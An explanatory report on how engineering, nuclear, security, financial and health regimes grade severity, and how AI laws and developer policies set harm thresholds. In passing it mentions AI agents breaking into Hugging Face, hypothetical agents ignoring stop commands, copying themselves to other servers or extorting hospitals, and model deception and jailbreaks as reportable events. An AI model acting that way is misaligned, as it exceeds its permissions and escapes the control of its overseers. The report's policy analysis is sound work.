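| E4 | B | C | D |

Suppose a software fault turns off both headlights on an unlit country road at night. The car could hit a tree at speed and kill the driver, so the severity is S3. If cars of this kind spend about 5% of their driving time on such roads, the exposure is E3. Most drivers would manage to brake in a straight line, but perhaps one in twenty would not, so the controllability is C2 and the table gives level B.

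If the car were sold in a market where people spend 15% of their driving time on unlit roads, exposure would be E4 and the level would be C. If the headlights dimmed over ten seconds instead of going out at once, nearly every driver could stop, so controllability would be C1 and the level would be A. Severity is the same in both variations. Lowering it from S3 to S2 would lower the level by one step, and lowering it to S1 would lower the level by two, with QM as the minimum.

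None of the three ratings measures how often the headlights will fail, since exposure is only the likelihood of being on a dark road. The level then limits how often the fault may happen, as the FAA's permitted probabilities do. For random hardware failures, the target is below 1 in 100 million per hour at level D and below 1 in 10 million per hour at level C. Software doesn't wear out at random, so the level instead determines how strictly engineers must design and test it.

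An integrity level is therefore not a severity level. If the headlights are level B and the steering is level D, a steering fault doesn't necessarily do worse damage. Both faults can kill, and the levels may differ only because of how often people drive in the dangerous situation and whether they can recover.

### The worst credible outcome

All three industries have to grade failures that can each end in many ways. If the brakes on an army truck fail, the driver may coast to a stop, hurt a colleague or kill a pedestrian. The failure has a range of possible severities, and two engineers who pick different points in that range will assign it different levels.

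Suppose there is a 2% chance that a truck's brakes will fail during its life, and that 90% of failures end harmlessly, 9% cause an injury that costs someone work days, and 1% kill someone. On the military scales, the three outcomes come out as follows:

| Outcome of the brake failure | Severity category | Probability over the truck's life | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck stops, minor repair | 4. Negligible | 1.8% (probable) | Medium |
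| Injury with lost work days | 3. Marginal | 0.18% (occasional) | Medium |
| Death | 1. Catastrophic | 0.02% (remote) | Serious |

An engineer who rates the typical outcome will record the brakes as a negligible hazard, and a manager who reviews only the top two categories will never see them. Rating the worst credible outcome puts them in category 1. In the headlight example, if most drivers who left the road suffered only bruises, rating the typical outcome would lower the severity from S3 to S1 and the integrity level from B to QM. The car maker would then have no special safety requirements to meet, even though the fault can kill.

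Changes in the military standard's wording show how hard it is to choose which outcome to grade. In 1993 the Department of Defense based severity on the "worst credible mishap". Guidance in its *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000) changed this to the "most reasonable credible mishap", which one engineer could take to mean the pedestrian's death and another the lost work days. The 2012 severity table lists what a mishap "could result in", which is closer to the worst case again, but it doesn't say how far towards the worst case to go.

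The word "credible" excludes far-fetched chains of events. Without it, almost every hazard would be rated catastrophic, because even a sticking glovebox could distract a driver and cause a collision with a school bus. But deciding whether an outcome is credible means judging how likely it is. A severity scale that uses the word therefore has a hidden probability cutoff, and raters who set that cutoff differently will disagree about severity even when they agree on all the facts.

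The FAA narrows the disagreement with more specific instructions. Engineers must count conditions that would make a failure worse, such as bad weather or a long diversion to the nearest airport, but they need to combine several of these conditions only if they expect them to occur together. They may dismiss a single failure as unforeseeable only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude that it would not happen, and they may not use a probability calculation to reach that conclusion. ISO 26262 narrows the range differently, by having engineers rate the headlights separately for a dark road and a lit street, so that each rating covers fewer possible outcomes.

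Pairing the worst outcome with the probability of a failure, rather than the probability of that outcome, exaggerates the risk. The truck's brakes have a 2% chance of failing but only a 0.02% chance of killing someone. An engineer who combines "catastrophic" with the 2% rates the risk as "high" instead of "serious", the lower level.

Even with the right probabilities, grading by the worst credible outcome puts many hazards in the top category. Nearly any fault in a truck's brakes, steering or tyres could credibly kill someone, so nearly all of them go in category 1, and severity no longer helps to decide which to fix first. Recording the typical outcome beside the worst credible one takes little effort and restores some of that information. The worst credible outcome should still determine the level, because underrating a fatal hazard is usually a worse mistake than inspecting a harmless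 one.

### What AI developers can borrow

AI developers can adopt the order of work directly, because they too must choose safeguards before they know how often a system will fail. They would find it much harder to adopt the permitted probabilities.

An airliner has a fixed number of seats, but a general-purpose model can affect anyone who uses it and many people who don't. If the top class began at two deaths, it would include both an accident that killed two people and a pandemic that an AI system helped someone start. Adding higher classes could lead to limits that no developer could show a system met. If a regulator allowed a crash that kills 200 people once in a billion hours, and wanted no more expected deaths from a catastrophe that kills a million, the catastrophe could happen only once in five trillion hours.

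A chatbot that answers a billion questions a day accumulates more operating experience in a week than an aircraft fleet does in decades, so its developer may have better statistics than Boeing on common mistakes that users notice. But those records contain little about disasters that have never happened, and an update to the model can make them out of date. The developer also can't calculate the probability of a rare failure from the failure rates of components, as aircraft engineers do, because nobody has those rates for the parts of a neural network. If a second copy of the model serves as a backup, the developer can't simply multiply the two failure probabilities to find the chance that both fail, because both copies may make the same mistake.

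The number of people exposed is also often unknown. Airlines log flight hours, and car makers can estimate how much time people spend driving in the dark, but the developer of a downloadable model may not know who is running it or whether they use it to write poems or to adjust insulin doses. Even when the number of uses is known, a limit taken from aviation can mislead. A chatbot that gives a billion answers a day would cause about one death a day if it made a fatal mistake once in a billion answers.

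Engineering standards mostly concern accidents. The FAA counts lightning and bird strikes among the outside events that engineers must consider, but excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. Much of the concern about AI is about deliberate misuse. Past frequency is a poor guide to such misuse, because attackers look for weak points, and one who finds a way past a safeguard will use it again and tell others. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. Many AI errors instead resemble those covered by a companion standard, ISO 21448, such as when a driver-assistance system works as designed but mistakes a white lorry for the sky.

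Engineers' methods for cases without good probabilities are more useful. The FAA exempts evacuation slides and emergency lighting from its probability limits because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate their likelihood. It instead requires particular design features or reliability tests. For new systems without adequate data, it lets manufacturers build in extra caution and relax it after gaining experience with the system in service. An AI regulator could, for example, require specific protections against AI helping people make biological weapons without first agreeing on how many people would try.

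The Department of Defense takes a similar approach to software. According to its 2012 standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is difficult to determine at best, and can't be derived from historical data. Engineers therefore combine severity with how much control the software has to get a "criticality index" from 1 to 5, which determines how much analysis and testing the software needs. At 1, they must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth. At 4, safety-specific testing is enough, and 5 is for software with no bearing on safety.

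Suppose a bank applies this to an AI agent that pays invoices and can transfer $10 million, a catastrophic loss on the military scale. The index is 1 whether or not a clerk has time to stop a payment. It improves to 2 if the agent can't complete a payment without the clerk and several independent checks would catch an error, and to 3 if the agent only supplies information for someone else's decision. If the bank caps the agent's total losses below $100,000, the severity becomes negligible and the index is 4 even when the agent acts alone.

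The bank can work all this out without estimating how often the agent makes mistakes, but it has to be realistic about whether the clerk would catch them. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify flight crew errors. It lets manufacturers count on a pilot's response only if the pilot would recognize the problem and could handle it without an excessive workload. A clerk who approves 400 payments an hour would not meet that standard, so the bank should rate the agent as if it acted alone. The required analysis is harder to copy, because engineers can read conventional code line by line, but a neural network's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. The bank would have to rely more on testing and on limits to what the agent can do.

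## How nuclear safety, cybersecurity, finance and public health grade events

Nuclear regulators, software security teams, banks and health ministries mostly grade events that have already happened or problems that someone has already found. They seldom need to forecast, so likelihood matters much less in their grading than in aircraft design. People grading AI incidents will face the same difficulties they do, such as how to grade a safeguard that failed without hurting anyone, or a hundred small failures with a single cause.

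### Nuclear events

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 0 to 7. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990 so that officials could quickly tell the public how serious an event was. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) explains that the designers wanted each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The steps are clearest for releases of radioactive material, which engineers convert to an equivalent amount of iodine-131, measured in terabecquerels (TBq).

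| Level | Name | Release, in TBq of iodine-131 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Above about 50,000 | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | About 5,000 to 50,000 | Waste tank explosion at Kyshtym, Russia, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | About 500 to 5,000 | Reactor fire at Windscale, UK, 1957 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to about 500 | Fatal exposure of workers at Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
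| 3 | Serious incident | (not used) | Fire that disabled safety systems at Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | (not used) | Emergency power fault at Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | (not used) | Breach of a plant's operating limits |

Officials grade each event on three criteria and keep the highest result. The criterion for people and the environment covers radioactive releases and radiation doses. One death from radiation makes an event at least Level 4, more than three deaths make it Level 5, and more than about 30 make it Level 6. The 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, is Level 5 because four people died after scrap collectors broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source.

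For large accidents, the rating depends more on the size of the release than on the doses people receive. A prompt evacuation can keep doses low even after a very large release, so a rating based on doses alone would understate the accident. The drawback is that the top levels don't measure harm to people very closely, since the same release would be Level 7 whether it happened in a desert or beside a city.

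The criterion for barriers on site covers damage that stays inside the plant. One of the manual's worked examples closely resembles the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. More than 10% of the reactor's fuel melted, but the containment held and nobody outside the plant could have received more than 0.8 millisieverts, less than most people get from natural sources in a year. The melted fuel still puts the event at Level 5.

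### Safeguards that fail without an accident

Most nuclear events harm nobody. If officials graded only consequences, they would rate nearly all of these events Level 0, whether trivial faults or near misses. They therefore also grade the loss of safeguards, under the third criterion, defence in depth.

Suppose a reactor has four diesel generators in case it loses power from the grid. If one fails a test and the others work, or if the grid fails and all four start, the event is Level 0. But if engineers discover that all four have been out of order for a month, the event is probably Level 3, even though the grid never failed. An event without actual consequences can score no higher than Level 3, however bad the accident it could have led to.

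The accident levels grade consequences, but the lower levels partly measure risk, because they also depend on likelihood. The diesels' failure is rated Level 3 because plants expect to lose grid power now and then. If the failed safeguard protects only against something expected less than once in a hundred years, the event is Level 2, and if the expected frequency is once in 10,000 years or less, it is Level 1. When the trigger does occur and every safeguard works, the order is reversed, so the rarest triggers give Level 2 and the common ones give Level 0. The IAEA reasons that preventing rare triggers is itself a layer of defence, and that layer has failed.

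AI developers should grade lost safeguards as well as injuries. Suppose a company finds that the filters meant to stop its model from helping with biological weapons were off for a month, and that nobody took advantage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts near misses as incidents, but a scale based on injuries would score this one zero, the same as a one-hour fault in a single spare filter.

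The company couldn't easily copy the rule for reactors, because it has no long record of how often people try to get such help. The method for research reactors and fuel plants suits the company better because it doesn't require that frequency. Officials using it ask how bad the consequences would be if every safeguard failed, and how many independent safeguards were still working. As with an aircraft's backups, the company should count two filters as one if the same trick could defeat both.

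The same INES rating can describe an injury or a narrow escape. At Level 3, a worker may have suffered severe radiation burns, or a facility may have gone a month without backup power. National officers record the basis of each rating on a form, but the form isn't public. An AI scale could avoid this weakness by publishing the criterion beside each rating.

### Fukushima's two ratings

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors lost their cooling. The IAEA's later guidance, *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), works through what officials could have known in the first days. The loss of cooling alone meant Level 3. Nobody knew how much fuel had melted or how much radioactive material had escaped, so the correct rating could have been anything from 3 to 7. In such cases the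 agency now suggests describing an event as "at least Level 3".

On 18 March 2011 the Japanese authorities rated the core damage at Fukushima Daiichi Units 1, 2 and 3 as three separate Level 5 events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), the IAEA (2011) reported. On 12 April they replaced these ratings with a single Level 7. *INES Rating on the Events* (2011), a notice from METI, the ministry responsible for Japan's nuclear regulator, put the radioactive release at 370,000 terabecquerels (TBq). Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission estimated 630,000 TBq.

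Fukushima's rating rose to Level 7 mainly because a different criterion decided it. Core damage can't score above Level 5, and until April the authorities had no estimate of the release on which to base a higher rating. Merging the three reactors into one event mattered less, because if they released 370,000 TBq between them, at least one must have released over 120,000, which is enough for Level 7 by itself. The IAEA reported "early signs of recovery" at the plant on the day the rating went up, so anyone who took the level as a measure of current danger would have been misled.

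Even so, the later guidance says officials should add up the releases from several reactors on one site, because the public is exposed to the total, but should rate the damage inside each reactor separately.

The new rating also put Fukushima at the same level as Chernobyl, which had released 5.2 million TBq. METI stressed that Fukushima had released only about a tenth of that. If the scale's tenfold steps continued past Level 7, Level 8 would start at 500,000 TBq and Level 9 at 5 million. Chernobyl would be Level 9, and Fukushima would be Level 7 or 8, depending on whose estimate is used.

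In 2011 the geophysicist David Smythe proposed a scale without a ceiling, the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale. It takes the base-10 logarithm of 20 times the release in TBq, which gives about 8.0 for Chernobyl and 6.9 for Fukushima on the ministry's figure. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, compares the proposal to replacing the Mercalli scale for earthquakes with the open-ended Richter scale. A continuous scale separates the worst cases better, but because this one measures only release, it gives no magnitude to a core that melts and stays inside its containment. The IAEA (2018) described a draft revision of the INES manual with updated terms, technical data and advice on communication, but did not mention a higher level.

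INES deliberately excludes malicious acts and harm to patients from their own radiation treatment. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, leaves medical events out of its ratings too. A country's list of INES events can therefore omit some radiation injuries. The IAEA also warns against judging operators by their ratings, because doing so gives them a reason to argue for lower ratings.

### Software flaws

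Security teams grade known weaknesses, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each weakness from 0 to 10 and rates 9.0 or higher as "critical". FIRST, an association of security teams, maintains the system.

Most published scores are base scores, which depend on fixed properties of the flaw and have two parts, exploitability and impact. Exploitability reflects how an attacker can reach the flaw and what else the attack requires, such as a password or a careless click by a user. Impact reflects how much of the system's data an attacker could read or change, and whether the attack could shut the system down.

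The arithmetic is easiest to follow in version 3.1, from 2019. Take a flaw that lets anyone on the internet seize complete control of a server, with no password and no help from a user, but doesn't reach beyond the software that contains it:

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) ≈ 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If the attacker has to touch the machine instead, the damage is the same but the first 0.85 becomes 0.2. Exploitability then falls to about 0.91 and the score to 6.8, which is rated "medium".

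CVSS uses "severity" more loosely than a scale of harm does. Its base score includes how easy an attack is, which affects its likelihood, but not whether anyone is attempting it. The score also leaves out what the affected computer is used for, so the same flaw gets the same score on a server that holds a hospital's patient records and on a computer that displays the canteen menu.

FIRST's user guide for CVSS version 3.1 states that CVSS measures severity, not risk, and that nobody should use the base score alone to assess risk. Many firms do so anyway, because the score is free and public, while finding out what each of their servers does takes work. If such a firm has 300 critical flaws and time to fix 20 a week, it will spend 15 weeks on them before it starts on a lower-rated flaw that criminals are already using.

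The best-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of a large share of the web's secure servers. It scored 5.0, or "medium", under the version of CVSS then in use. The formula counted it as a partial leak of data from one machine, and did not include how many machines were affected or how valuable the leaked data was. Fixing flaws in order of score also misses combinations, since an attacker may use one medium flaw to get into a network and another to take it over.

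FIRST has tried to make it clear what a CVSS score leaves out. CVSS has long had optional parts that cover current attacks and the user's own circumstances. Since version 4.0, released in 2023, the label is supposed to show which parts went into a score. "CVSS-B" means the base score alone, and "CVSS-BTE" means the score also accounts for threats and the environment.

A severity scale for AI needs the same kind of label. Suppose a company scores a jailbreak 9 out of 10 because it unlocks detailed help with poisons. Beside the score, the company should state that the number doesn't reflect how many people know the jailbreak or whether a filter in the finished product would catch the answer. Otherwise a customer may read the 9 as a forecast of harm. CVSS shows that a warning in the manual is not enough, because most people see only the number.

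### Bank outages

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes banks, insurers and other financial firms report major computer incidents to their supervisors. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents DORA's thresholds as a middle ground between legal phrases that nobody can measure and cutoffs as high as those in California's SB 53.

In general, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two thresholds. A malicious intrusion into a critical service that could lead to data losses is enough without a second one. There are further criteria, including damage to the firm's reputation, but four of the thresholds are simple numbers. Suppose a faulty update knocks out a bank's payment app three times in four months, with different customers losing service each time:

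| | Threshold | Each outage | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients affected | Over 10% of the service's clients, or over 100,000 | 40,000 (2%) | 120,000 (6%) |
| Duration | Incident over 24 hours, or a critical service down for over 2 hours | 90 minutes | 90 minutes each time |
| Countries | At least two EU members | One | One |
| Cost | Over €100,000 | €45,000 | €135,000 |

No single outage crosses any threshold. But DORA's detailed rules treat repeated incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Together, the three outages cross the thresholds for clients and cost, so the bank has to report them. All but the smallest firms must check for such patterns every month.

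The client threshold works for firms of different sizes because it can be met at either 10% of clients or 100,000 clients. A small lender reaches 10% long before 100,000. The cost threshold is fixed at €100,000, which is very little for a large bank, and that is a good reason to require a second threshold as well.

AI incidents need a similar rule, because a model can repeat one mistake at a very large scale. Gomez and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which generated about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual deepfakes an hour at its peak. They estimate that a single image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, but that the millions of images together might rate 4 or 5.

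The bank can add up its losses from the three incidents, but it can't always add up the customers affected. If the same 40,000 customers had lost service each time, a total of 120,000 would count each of them three times.

"Root cause" is also harder to define for AI. Defining it as "the model makes things up" would group nearly every error into one incident, while defining it as one exact prompt would link almost none. Grouping errors by a specific defect that the developer could fix, such as a missing check on images of real people, is more useful. A bank can see all its own outages, but a hospital and a law firm that use the same model may each see one odd error and never learn of the other's. The developer, or whoever runs a public database, would have to count these errors together.

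### Diseases reported at the first case

Health authorities sometimes have to act before harm accumulates. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require a government to notify the World Health Organization of even one case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or human influenza caused by a new subtype. The government must do so within 24 hours of assessing the case, even if the patient is recovering well.

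For other outbreaks, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, officials must report the outbreak. Answering them takes more judgement than checking the list of four diseases, and a government worried about losing tourists may find reasons to answer no.

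AI regulators could likewise list a few events that companies must report without proof of harm. Gomez and colleagues apply the idea to theft of a model's weights, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control over its model. Waiting for proof makes little sense for theft, because the developer can detect that its weights were copied but probably not what the thief does with them.

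Such a list works only if people can tell whether a listed event has happened. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, and investigators may be able to confirm from a log that someone copied a model's weights. But "loss of control" could describe anything from an agent that ignores a stop command for two seconds to one that has copied itself to another company's servers. Each entry would need criteria for what counts, like a medical case definition.

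A list also covers only the dangers its authors thought of, so the general questions are still necessary. Covid-19, for example, was not on the health list in December 2019 because nobody yet knew the disease existed.

As with SB 53's critical safety incidents, an event should not get a high severity level just because it is on the list. One case of smallpox in an isolated laboratory worker is an emergency for the authorities, but if the disease does not spread, the harm is one person's illness.

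## Where AI laws and developers draw the line now

Few AI laws or company policies grade harm in steps, as the nuclear scale does. Most set a single threshold above which harm counts as "catastrophic" or "severe" and brings extra duties, and they don't grade harm below it. In the United States, the threshold is usually more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU's AI Act uses a term that applies from one death, and OpenAI's safety policy uses one that applies from thousands.

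| Law, bill or policy | Term | Where it begins | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | The same (originally 100 casualties) | Applies from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Virtually the same | Mostly applies from January 2027 |
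| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | The same | Federal bill, introduced July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Power to block a model | The same numbers, if the risk is imminent | Leaked October 2026, under revision |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | One death, or serious harm to one person's health, among others | Adopted 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | "Significant impact" on the EU market, with no number | Duties since August 2025 |
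| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Four grades | Numbers for each of the top three grades | In force since November 2025 |
| OpenAI | Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Policy of April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm | No number, because society should decide | Paper of April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | Policy of 2023, since revised |

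### How 50 people became the American floor

California set the pattern in September 2025 with SB 53. The law requires the casualties or damage to arise from a "single incident" but doesn't define that phrase, according to its text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Suppose an unsupervised AI agent extorts $2 million from each of 600 hospitals over a month. The $1.2 billion total exceeds the law's damage threshold if the extortion counts as one incident, but no single loss comes close if it counts as 600. The EU's rule for banks would resolve this by adding up repeated incidents with the same root cause, but SB 53's definitions include no similar rule.

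Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. If a cyberattack destroyed $600 million of a company's property and its shares then lost $3 billion in value, only the $600 million would count. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators added this exclusion and several others to address opponents' concerns. The committee's summary overstates the threshold by giving it as more than 50 deaths, when serious injuries also count.

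Some harms fall outside the definition no matter how many people they hurt. A developer doesn't have to count the risk from information that people can find in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). This excludes a poison recipe from an old chemistry textbook, but not one available only from a rival's chatbot. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, such as a lawful military strike planned with a model's help.

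New York initially set a higher threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. That version also prohibited deployments that posed a risk of such harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced that article of the law with one that uses California's definition and focuses on disclosure and reporting.

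AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, which dates Hochul's signature to 27 March 2026, describes the changes as covering fewer developers and reducing penalties. But the amendments also made the law stricter on developers by lowering the severity threshold. An attack that seriously injured 70 people would have fallen short of the original threshold but exceeds the new one. Gluck points out that the amendments also dropped a requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Those activities now need only "materially contribute" to it.

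Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the state's definition "virtually identical" to the other two, but the Illinois law imposes heavier duties. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, it is the first state AI law to require developers to hire independent auditors.

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, has the same floor. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) differs from California's law more in the causes it covers than in its numbers. It adds cyber weapons to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". Simple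 advice that nobody had published might therefore count, even if any chemistry student could have worked it out.

The bill's tiers sort companies by size. A "very large" developer is one with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill comes closer to grading harm in its test for adequate safeguards, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. That test can distinguish a risk of 60 deaths from an equally likely risk of six million, which the floor cannot do.

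The legislative findings in California and New York give no reason for choosing 50, and most of these texts have no mechanism for revisiting it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but isn't required to do so for "catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the computing and financial thresholds that decide which companies it covers, partly to keep up with inflation, but not the $1 billion property threshold. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $744 million in today's money, so that threshold will slowly fall in real terms. New York is a partial exception, because the office that enforces its law can recommend changes to any part of it in yearly reports from 2028.

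### The argument over when to block a model

California's floor attracted little public attention until Anthropic proposed using it to help decide when the government could block a model, a more drastic use than disclosure. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the floor from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

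TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that causing $999 million of damage and killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem". The same joke could be made about any cutoff, and it is slightly wrong about this one. The draft's cutoff applies to what a model might do, so the Commerce Department could act before anyone was hurt. But the department would have to persuade a federal judge that a disaster above the cutoff was imminent, and it would have no power over a model that threatened 49 people.

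Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the criticism in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the company took the threshold directly from California law, and that the threshold neither absolves companies of liability nor restricts the government's other tools. He also conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". The company committed more firmly to rewriting a different part of the draft, on overriding state laws.

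SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, is a weak precedent for the draft's floor. That law uses the floor to decide which risks a developer must assess and write about, while the draft uses it to decide when the government may keep a product off the market. Someone could argue that such a drastic step needs a higher floor than disclosure does, or a lower one because some AI disasters would be irreversible, but California's legislators didn't have to answer that question. The point about other tools is also only partly reassuring, because the draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model.

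Mowshowitz thinks the complaints about the number are valid. He sees the thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who want them lower, and the industry, which wants them higher. He argues that the politics have changed because there are now real examples. The example he gives is Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. If an intrusion like that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion, the harm is below the threshold. It may still be good evidence of a risk of harm above the threshold, since agents that can break into one company can probably break into a more dangerous target.

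Anthropic's draft has the same numerical floor as the FRONTIER Act, the bill the draft's critics prefer, and both require an imminent risk. The main difference is who decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by issuing a written finding, or for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, and the developer could challenge the order afterwards (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Under Anthropic's draft, the department must go to court first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the judge would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer, its users and the public.

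Lowering the floor from 50 people to 10 would therefore not resolve most of the objections. It would make very little difference for biological weapons, because nobody can forecast an attack precisely enough to distinguish 40 deaths from 60. It would matter more for cyberattacks and escaped AI agents, which may cause limited damage several times before they cause a great deal.

### Incidents that count with fewer victims

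Laws on reporting incidents often apply at lower levels of harm than laws on catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, how much lower depends on the type of incident. Some deception by a model is a "critical safety incident" even if nobody is hurt, but losing control of a model or having its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) stolen counts only if someone is injured or killed as a result.

According to the California committee, legislators narrowed some categories late in the process to incidents that cause harm. The FRONTIER Act would remove that requirement, so theft of model weights or loss of control would qualify even if no harm resulted. This would give officials earlier warning, although the bill doesn't define loss of control.

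The EU's AI Act has a lower floor for harm. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

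The item on fundamental rights omits the word "serious", so one unlawful rejection of a job applicant could qualify, while a fire that destroyed a garden shed probably would not. The definition also has no levels above "serious", so a regulator who receives a hundred reports of serious incidents can't tell from the label whether they concern rejected applicants or deaths.

"Systemic risk", the AI Act's term for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, is much vaguer. Article 3(65) requires a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, rights or society, and the harm must be able to spread at scale. It doesn't specify a number of victims. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold helps to decide which developers have duties, but it doesn't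 measure how severe the harm from their models could be.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control. They must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached, so that the company decides in advance where the next tier begins. The tiers must be based on the model's capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. Each company defines its own tiers, so the same tier number could mean different things at different companies.

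The Cyberspace Administration of China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which were not made for AI, sort incidents into four grades. Among other criteria, an incident is "relatively major" if it exposes the personal data of a million people or causes direct losses of 5 million yuan (about $700,000). It is "major" at 10 million people or 20 million yuan, and "particularly major" at 100 million people or 100 million yuan. These grades depend on what happened, so they measure severity. They would cover the theft of a chatbot's user records by hackers, but not a death caused by the chatbot's medical advice, because no network has failed.

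China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, also proposes grading AI risks by a system's setting, capability and scale of use. The grade doesn't depend on how much harm the system has caused, so it can't replace a scale for incidents.

### Developers' floors are higher

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic gave nearly the same figures as examples of catastrophe in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Both thresholds are far above the American legal one. An attack that killed 400 people would be eight times California's threshold but would not meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm."

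SB 53 limits how much this gap matters by requiring large developers' published frameworks to cover risks that meet California's definition of catastrophic. OpenAI therefore can't use its own higher threshold as a reason to leave out a foreseeable attack with 400 victims. Customers outside California who read only the company's definition might not realize that the state's is stricter.

Google DeepMind has declined to set a numerical threshold for severe harm. In an April 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence, its researchers argued that society, not the company, should decide what counts as severe, based on how much risk people will tolerate. This is reasonable, because a company that profits from a model has an interest in setting the threshold high. But DeepMind's staff have to choose safeguards before society agrees. The company's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework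 ties several of its thresholds to additional expected harm on a severe scale, and whoever applies them needs some idea of how much harm that is.

### Capability thresholds as a substitute for severity

All three companies base most of their decisions on capability thresholds rather than casualty estimates, because they can test what a model can do before anyone has used it to hurt people. According to Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, the company's policy sets out how it evaluates and mitigates risks as its models become more capable. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, keeps that approach. It covers, among other risks, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons.

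OpenAI has two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. One way to reach "Critical" is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

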